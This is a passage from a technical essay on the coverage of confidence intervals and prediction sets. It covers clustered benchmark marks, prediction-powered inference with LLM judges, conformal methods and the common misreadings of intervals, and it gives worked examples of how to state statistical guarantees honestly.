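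Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered data by giving each passage its own accuracy, scattered around the model's overall accuracy. A common remedy adds the correlations within each passage to the standard error, but its intervals still had too little coverage at small sample sizes. Only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each passage reached nominal coverage at every size, and it had the same structure as the process that generated the data. In further checks, the researchers varied the overall accuracies but apparently not the distribution that determines how strongly the marks cluster, so the Bayesian model may do less well on real benchmarks.

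Clustering can be much stronger in practice. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests language models on strategic games, with many trials that share a prompt, a history and a game. It computes both Wilson intervals and intervals from resampling whole groups of related trials. The resampled intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide for single models and 7.6 times as wide for the pooled estimate. If the wider intervals are about right, a "95%" Wilson interval for a single model covers the true value roughly 37% of the time.

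That error is far larger than the 2.5 points the standard interval loses on independent marks. Other formulas for independent data, even Clopper–Pearson, do not help. Resampling groups is an approximation that needs many groups. Anglin found that when texts share authors, an accurate interval needs corrections for both the smaller effective sample size and the limited number of authors.

### A few true labels and many model labels

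Human marks are expensive, so testers increasingly let a language model do the marking. Prediction-powered inference combines human and model marks. Suppose people have marked 50 replies, and a model has marked the same 50 and 10,000 others. People accept 84% of the 50 and the model accepts 90%, a difference of 6 points. The model accepts 92% of the other 10,000. The basic method subtracts the 6 points from this 92%, which gives an estimate of 86%.

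Poor model marks add noise to this estimate but don't bias it, because a systematic error affects the shared replies and the others equally. A tuned version called PPI++ computes 84% + λ × (92% − 90%), where the weight λ comes from the correlation between human and model marks on the shared replies. Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the model's marks.

Let ρ be the correlation between human and model marks. If model marks are plentiful, then as the number n of human marks grows, the variance of PPI++ approaches 1 − ρ² times the variance of the human average, a factor that is never above 1. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes this as a guarantee that using the predictions never increases the asymptotic variance. The paper that introduced PPI++ makes a stronger claim, that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only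 the labeled data".

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the variance at finite n, assuming an unlimited supply of model marks. Estimating λ from the few human marks introduces error, which adds variance. For normally distributed data, PPI++ has a lower variance than the human marks alone if and only if |ρ| is above 1/√(n − 2). A safer version, cross-fitting, chooses λ on one half of the human marks, applies it to the other half, swaps the halves and averages the results. Its threshold is 1/√(n/2 − 2). The table gives the variance under cross-fitting, calculated with their formula, relative to that of the human marks alone.

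| Correlation ρ | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Correlation needed for a gain | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.14 | any above 0 |

If the model's marks are unrelated to the human marks, the cross-fitted estimate has exactly the variance of an average of n − 2 human marks, whatever the distribution. Using the model's marks is then equivalent to losing two human marks, which matters with 10 but hardly at all with 1,000. The limit theorem is correct, but it leaves out this loss, and people most want the method when they have few human marks.

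For other distributions, the exact variance depends on further features of the data. Mani and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of AlphaFold protein predictions that the PPI++ paper had also used. They drew small samples 50,000 times and treated the average of the full dataset as the true value. The correlation was 0.81, so the formulas for normal data predict a gain starting at 8 labels with cross-fitting and 4 without it. The actual gains began at 20 and 10 labels, respectively.

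Without cross-fitting, the intervals were also too short. The usual standard error formula treats λ as known, and Mani and colleagues proved that it always gives a smaller variance than the formula for human marks alone, even when the model's marks are random noise. With 20 labels, coverage on the AlphaFold data was 87%. Cross-fitting largely avoided the problem.

The shortfall is larger if the same few labels also train the model that supplies the marks. In simulations in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), nominal 95% intervals covered the true value about 58% of the time when a tenth of the data had true labels, 84% with a fifth and 91% with three tenths. With cross-fitting, coverage was close to 95% when at least a fifth of the data had true labels. The asymptotic approximation works well at larger sample sizes. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with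 Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reports coverage close to the nominal level in simulations with n = 1,000 and n = 10,000.

A good model may also fail to help even in the limit, because λ uses only the overall correlation. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, construct predictions that rise with the outcome in one half of the cases and fall with it in the other. The overall correlation is zero, so the best λ is zero. Using only the half where they rise together would reduce the variance.

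*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb based on simulations. Correcting for a model's marking errors is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4, and a model with ρ² below 0.2 is too poor to use. These thresholds are higher than that of Mani and colleagues, which corresponds to a ρ² of 0.02 with 100 human marks and cross-fitting, because theirs is the point above which correction gives any gain, however small. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human marks.

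### Coverage that rises slowly

For more complicated estimates, even 1,000 observations can be too few. *Evaluating the Impact of Treating the Optimal Subgroup* (Luedtke and van der Laan, 2016) estimates how much a population would gain if doctors gave a treatment only to the kinds of patient it helps. The data have to show both who those patients are and how much they gain. Luedtke and van der Laan gave theoretical grounds for expecting their 95% interval to have the right coverage in the limit. They also simulated trials with four patient characteristics and a yes/no outcome.

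In the three scenarios in which the treatment helped some patients, coverage rose slowly with the sample size and came close to 95% only at 4,000 patients. Almost all the intervals that missed the true value were below it. In a finite sample the estimated subgroup is never quite the best one, so the estimated gain tends to be too small, and this error shrinks slowly.

A rival method reached about 95% coverage in those scenarios at large sample sizes, although the authors had no proof that it would do so in all of them. It would have looked better than the method with theoretical support if the simulations had included only helpful treatments. But in two scenarios where no patient benefited, the rival's coverage was 90% or lower at every sample size tested, while the other method's coverage stayed above 95% with 500 or more patients.

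### Choosing what to simulate

The random error of a simulation is easy to reduce. In the benchmark study, coverage figures varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point between repetitions. The choice of distributions to simulate matters much more, since the results give no information about any others. Limit theorems can help with this choice.

Kabaila and Kuveke (2017), in *The large sample coverage probability of confidence intervals in general regression models*, re-examined a published analysis of 1,976 observations on oral contraceptives and heart attacks. The original analyst had tested whether two terms in the model were zero, dropped them, and reported a 95% interval of [1.97, 5.48] for the odds ratio. Kabaila and Kuveke derived a formula for the large-sample coverage of such an interval, in a setup where the two terms shrink as n grows and so stay hard to detect. The formula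 gave a minimum coverage of 33%.

They then simulated 40,000 datasets of the actual size at each of 101 values of the two terms. The lowest simulated coverage was nearly the same as the formula predicted and occurred close to the predicted location. The simulations took five and a half hours and the formula 3.5 seconds. The formula can therefore quickly find where coverage is low, and simulation can confirm it at the actual sample size. The recommended interval, which keeps both terms, is [1.15, 11.13].

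### Checks for one application

For yes/no marks, a computer can calculate the exact coverage of any interval method at thousands of accuracies in seconds, so the tester does not need to simulate. The tester should check the whole range of accuracies consistent with the data, about 0.80 to 0.94 after 88 right answers, in small steps because coverage can change abruptly between nearby accuracies. If the marks are independent, these calculations are enough to choose a method.

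To check whether questions are independent, the tester needs to know how they arose. The tester can group them by passage or source and recompute the interval by resampling whole groups. If the interval becomes much wider, the number of groups is a better guide to precision than the number of questions. If every trial uses the same scenario, no calculation can show how results vary between scenarios. *Not the Same Protector* used a single scenario and warns that its intervals do not support conclusions beyond it.

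For prediction-powered inference, the best check uses a large set of human labels from a similar task. The tester repeatedly draws samples of the intended size from that set, computes the interval for each, and counts how many intervals contain the full set's average, as Mani and colleagues did with the protein data. Without such a set, the tester can enter a range of plausible correlations into Mani and colleagues' formula before seeing the results. Computing both the prediction-powered interval and the interval from human labels alone, then reporting the shorter one, would lower the coverage, as model selection does.

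Prediction sets are the easiest to check, because the user can count misses on fresh labelled cases, as researchers did with the tissue images. With 900 cases, the measured coverage of a 90% method has a standard error of one percentage point. This check requires no formula or model of the data, but the fresh cases must resemble future ones. It can also miss rare failures. If a type of case makes up 3 in 10,000 of the population, a sample of 10,000 has a 5% chance of containing none.

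## How to state a guarantee when one dataset is in hand

Readers often misunderstand a confidence interval reported without explanation. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) asked 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at Dutch universities about a fictitious professor who reports that the 95% confidence interval for a mean runs from 0.1 to 0.4. Respondents marked six statements about this result as true or false. All six were false, and the instructions said that this was possible.

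| | First-year students | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the mean lies in the interval with 95% probability | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Agreed that "we can be 95% confident" that it does | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| Agreed that in 95% of repeated experiments the mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66% | 79% | 58% |
| Average number of the six statements marked true | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
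| Marked all six false | 2% | 0% | 3% |

The third statement is false because a new experiment would give a new interval, while the true mean would not change. The first-year students had not yet taken a course on statistical inference, but the researchers did hardly any better. Researchers' self-rated experience with statistics was almost unrelated to the number of errors they made.

Someone who tossed a coin for each of the six statements would mark three true on average and would mark all six false 1.6% of the time, so the survey cannot distinguish a firm wrong belief from guessing. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, repeated the survey with two added statements that they considered correct. First-year students endorsed the correct and incorrect statements equally often, as guessers would, while master's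 students favored the correct ones. But one of the added statements, that the mean has a 95% probability of being inside the reported range, is disputed.

The phrase "95% confident" is also disputed. In a discussion of the survey, one commenter defended it as the textbook meaning of a confidence interval. Gelman replied in *Problematic interpretations of confidence intervals* that the phrase is fine in many simple problems but fails as a general rule. Some valid methods occasionally return an empty interval, and nobody can be 95% confident that an empty interval contains the true value. Other critics suggested that respondents had read the survey's statements in unusual but correct senses. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) answered in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* that such readings only restate the definition and imply nothing about where the mean lies.

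Later surveys found similar difficulty. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies, about 12 of which tested how more than 5,700 people in total interpreted confidence intervals. In several American studies of medical residents and nursing teachers, between 12% and 46% answered the interval questions correctly. Some of the surveys contained the error they were meant to detect. In one, the answer scored as best was "95% likelihood that the true relative risk falls between 1.10 and 2.45".

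A writer can prevent some of these misreadings by stating the sample size, the class of distributions, what the guarantee averages over, any proven rate or bound, and the result of a check on similar data. The following five common claims leave out most of these details.

### "The interval has 95% coverage"

A reader who sees this next to the interval from 80% to 93% will attach the 95% to those two numbers. The tester with 88 right answers out of 100 could write instead:

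> The 95% Wilson interval for the model's accuracy is 80% to 93%. If many testers each drew 100 independent questions from the same population, at least 93% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy, provided that accuracy is between 80% and 94%.

In the second sentence, the percentage describes the method's performance over repeated sets of 100 questions. The phrase "independent questions from the same population" specifies the class of distributions. Because the marks are yes/no, the 93% can be calculated exactly, without the rate or the simulation. Within the stated range, coverage is lowest at an accuracy of about 0.915, where it is just over 93%. The range is necessary because the Wilson interval's coverage is lower at some accuracies very close to 1.

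With the Clopper–Pearson interval, which runs from 80.0% to 93.6%, the tester can simply write that coverage is "at least 95%", whatever the true accuracy is. The interval is less than one point wider, but that may be worth accepting so that the reader has no condition to remember.

The rewrite also specifies that the interval is for the model's accuracy, because readers often take an interval as a forecast of the next result. Lytsy and colleagues describe a common belief that 95% of future averages will fall within the original 95% interval, but the figure is about 83%. Both the first score and the next one vary by chance, so predicting the next score requires a wider range. For another set of 100 questions, that range is roughly 79 to 97 correct answers.

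### "The method is asymptotically calibrated"

Suppose a developer recalibrated a model by histogram binning, with 1,000 labelled examples in 10 bins. Gupta and Ramdas's bound allows a statement about that sample size:

With 1,000 calibration examples in 10 bins, all ten output probabilities are within 16 percentage points of the true frequencies for at least 90% of calibration sets. This holds for every data distribution, provided that the examples and future cases are independent draws from it. If the true frequencies in the bins are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, all ten outputs are within about 11 points for 90% of calibration sets.

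The statement omits "asymptotically" because the bound makes the word unnecessary. The developer can promise the 16 points without knowing the distribution, and the 11 points show how cautious that promise is in one plausible case. The developer should calculate the second figure for frequencies like those in the actual data. A reader also needs the number of bins, since the same 1,000 examples in 20 bins would give a weaker bound.

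After temperature scaling, the developer can't write the first two sentences, because no distribution-free bound of this kind exists for it at any sample size. The claim then depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve relating scores to frequencies, and the developer should state that assumption. The evidence has to come from fresh labelled cases. The developer can group them by output, with one group for outputs between 65% and 75%, for example, and report each group's size and how often its answers were right.

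### "Coverage is guaranteed for any sample size"

This is true of split conformal prediction with exchangeable data, and it would be just as true for a hospital that calibrated on 10 images as for one that calibrated on 200. Suppose a hospital used 200 images and a 90% target, then tried the sets on 900 fresh images and found the right label in 806 of them. It could write:

> The prediction sets contain the right label at least 90% of the time, on average over calibration sets of 200 images and over new images. About 98% of calibration sets of this size give coverage of at least 85%. Both statements assume that all images are independent draws from one population. On 900 fresh images from this hospital, the sets contained the right label 89.6% of the time.

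The first sentence is the usual guarantee with its average spelled out. The second uses the Beta distribution of coverage to describe the single calibration set the hospital will rely on. With 10 images, the hospital would have to write "about 80%" in the second sentence. The average never falls below 90%, so nobody needs a rate for a shortfall.

The third sentence states the independence assumption because the second sentence depends on it. The check on fresh images has a standard error of one percentage point, so 89.6% is consistent with the target. If doctors will rely on the sets for one type of tissue, the hospital should also report the coverage for that type and the number of images it is based on.

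### "The error vanishes as data grow"

The repair company from the earlier example might switch to the adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès, which changes the size of its intervals after every job. The long-run share of misses approaches 10%, but the company has a finite number of repairs. Suppose it replays 10,000 past repairs in order with a step size of 0.01, and the intervals miss 1,040 times. It could write:

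> For any sequence of 10,000 repair times, the share of intervals that miss the true time is within 0.91 percentage points of 10%. The bound is 91/T for T repairs, so after 1,000 repairs it is 9.1 points. In a replay of 10,000 past repairs, 10.4% of the intervals missed. The share ranged from 7% to 16% in blocks of 500 repairs, and the median interval was 50 minutes wide.

The company gives the constant 91 as well as the rate, because a reader who saw only the rate might assume that the error is already small after 100 repairs. The guarantee covers every possible sequence, which is the widest possible class. Because an average over time can hide a bad month, the company also gives the range for blocks of 500 repairs. It reports the width because a rule that alternates between including all possible outcomes and including none also has the right share of misses.

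Sometimes a proof gives a rate without a constant, as with the recent exponents for sequential calibration. It is then accurate to say that the error shrinks at that rate and that the proof gives no figure for 10,000 rounds. That figure has to come from a replay or simulation of the same length.

### "This prediction is 90% certain"

A customer with an old boiler receives a predicted repair time of 35 to 85 minutes, from split conformal prediction calibrated on 99 past repairs. The 90% belongs to all repairs taken together, and old boilers may be harder to predict. Suppose the company checks 100 recent repairs on boilers older than 20 years and finds that 81 of the times fell inside their intervals. It could tell the customer:

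> The repair will probably take 35 to 85 minutes. We calibrated our intervals on 99 past repairs. They are right for about 90% of all repairs, but they were right for only 81 of the last 100 repairs on boilers as old as yours.

The qualified version gives a different number. The intervals covered 81 of 100 repairs on old boilers, and the 95% Wilson interval for coverage is 72% to 87%, so the shortfall from 90% is very unlikely to be chance. The company should probably calibrate old boilers separately and send a wider interval for them. No bound can replace checking coverage on old boilers, because no useful distribution-free method guarantees 90% coverage for each individual repair.

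"90% certain" can be reasonable when the forecaster means it as a personal probability and has no information that sets this repair apart from the others. A Bayesian can also calculate a probability for the individual repair, and should then state the model and the prior. If the figure is a model's own output, such as 90% beside an answer, the writer should say how often the model was right on fresh cases with similar outputs.

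### Papers that state their limits

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, study a system that answers a question only when its uncertainty score is low enough. They use a calibration set to choose the threshold so that at most 15% of the accepted answers are wrong. The usual finite-sample theorem requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. In their setting, rejecting a wrong answer lowers the loss and rejecting a right answer raises it, so they prove only an asymptotic result. In a remark after their theorem, they write that their result "should not be presented as a finite-sample or conditional-on-calibration guarantee".

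Lin and Dong then use 100 random splits of the data for each setting to measure what the theorem does not cover. On a conversational reading test, calibration with 100 examples gave an average error rate of 12.7%, below the 15% target, but 26% of the splits exceeded the target. With 1,500 examples, the average was 14.5% and 12% of the splits exceeded the target, though part of that 12% may come from chance in the test sets. A method based on exact confidence bounds exceeded the target in at most 3% of splits, but the share of answers it accepted was about seven percentage points lower. Lin and Dong recommend always reporting the average together with the share of splits that exceed the target, the share in which no threshold works, and the effect of the calibration set's size.

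Mao (2026), in *Conformal prediction for censored life history data*, predicts how many days heart patients will spend alive and out of hospital over a year, when some patients leave the study early. The theorem gives a minimum coverage, averaged over new patients, that holds "for at least a 1 − δ fraction of calibration samples", and a formula for how far coverage may fall below the target. With 400 patients, δ = 0.1 and nobody leaving early, this margin is 11.6 points, so a 90% target guarantees 78.4% coverage. If a patient's chance of staying to the end may be as low as 50%, the margin grows to 35 points.

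That bound is loose. With complete data the method reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction, which gives coverage of about 88% or more for nine in ten calibration sets of size 400. Mao's simulations with 400 patients gave average coverage close to 90%, even when 60% of follow-ups ended early. The theorem also includes a term for errors in two fitted models, one for who leaves the study and one for what happens to patients afterwards. The user can't calculate this term, so Mao simulated errors in the models. When both models omitted the same risk factor, coverage fell to 72.7%.

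Song's review has a table of guarantees about change points, the moments when the distribution of a sequence shifts. For each guarantee, the table lists the exact target and the conditions, with a separate column for conclusions that do not follow. According to one entry, a test with the right error rate at one date chosen in advance may not have that rate after a search over many dates. In Song's simulations, thresholds set for a single date had error rates of 4% to 6% at that date, but 30% to 51% when applied to the highest score over all candidate dates. Song also reports error rates for the one threshold estimated in the simulation, and explains that the unconditional rate would average over repeated calibration sets.

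Some methods guarantee coverage only on average across many cases, and then the average is the most important part of the claim. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2021) covers studies that estimate many effects at once, such as the quality of each teacher in a district, and pull the noisy estimates towards a common value. The usual 95% intervals around such estimates assume that the true effects follow a normal distribution, and if they don't, coverage can be as low as 74%. The new intervals have coverage of at least 95% on average across all the teachers, whatever the distribution, once the researchers know how widely the effects are spread. In an application to American neighborhoods, their length was between 12% and 25% of the length of the ordinary intervals. Armstrong and colleagues state that they give up the guarantee for each individual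 unit. An official comparing districts may accept this, but a teacher reading her own interval needs to know that the 95% is an average over all the teachers.

A small table can be enough to state a guarantee. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability*, combine several estimates of one causal effect, each of which may be biased. Each row of their table gives one assumption about the biases and shows whether a confidence interval for the effect and a prediction interval for a further method's estimate are each valid under it.

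### A short version and a long one

Qualifications can obscure the main message. Someone choosing between two models wants to know which is better, and may skip a paragraph that begins with four conditions. The form of a result does affect how people interpret it. In Australian studies that Lytsy and colleagues describe, 39% of students read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. But both formats were short, so the comparison doesn't show whether a fully qualified sentence works better than a bare one.

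The tester can keep the message short by asking how much the numbers would change if each condition failed. The difference between 93% and 95% coverage would hardly move the ends of the interval, so it can wait for the longer version. The source of the questions matters far more, because an interval for one kind of question may be badly wrong for another. The number of questions takes two words and gives the reader a sense of scale. If the tester drew the questions at random from a large bank, one sentence is enough:

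> The model answered 88 of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly (95% interval for its accuracy on the full question bank: 80% to 93%).

A report's methods section, or a note beneath a table, has room for the rest:

A tester drew 100 questions at random from a bank of 20,000, and the model answered 88 correctly. The 95% Wilson interval for the model's accuracy on the whole bank is 80% to 93%. The 95% describes the method. If many testers each drew 100 questions at random from this bank, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. An exact calculation puts the share at 93% or more for any true accuracy between 80% and 94%. These data alone cannot show whether this interval is one of the few that miss. A Bayesian calculation that treats every accuracy as equally likely beforehand gives the same range, with a 95% probability that it contains the true accuracy. The result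 does not apply to other kinds of question or to later versions of the model.

The random draw does a lot of work in both versions, because it makes the marks almost independent by design. If the tester instead wrote five questions on each of 20 passages, and marks on the same passage have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 questions carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. That condition changes the numbers a great deal, so it belongs in the short version:

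> The model answered 88 of 100 questions correctly, with five questions on each of 20 passages. An approximate 95% interval for its accuracy on passages of this kind is 73% to 95%.
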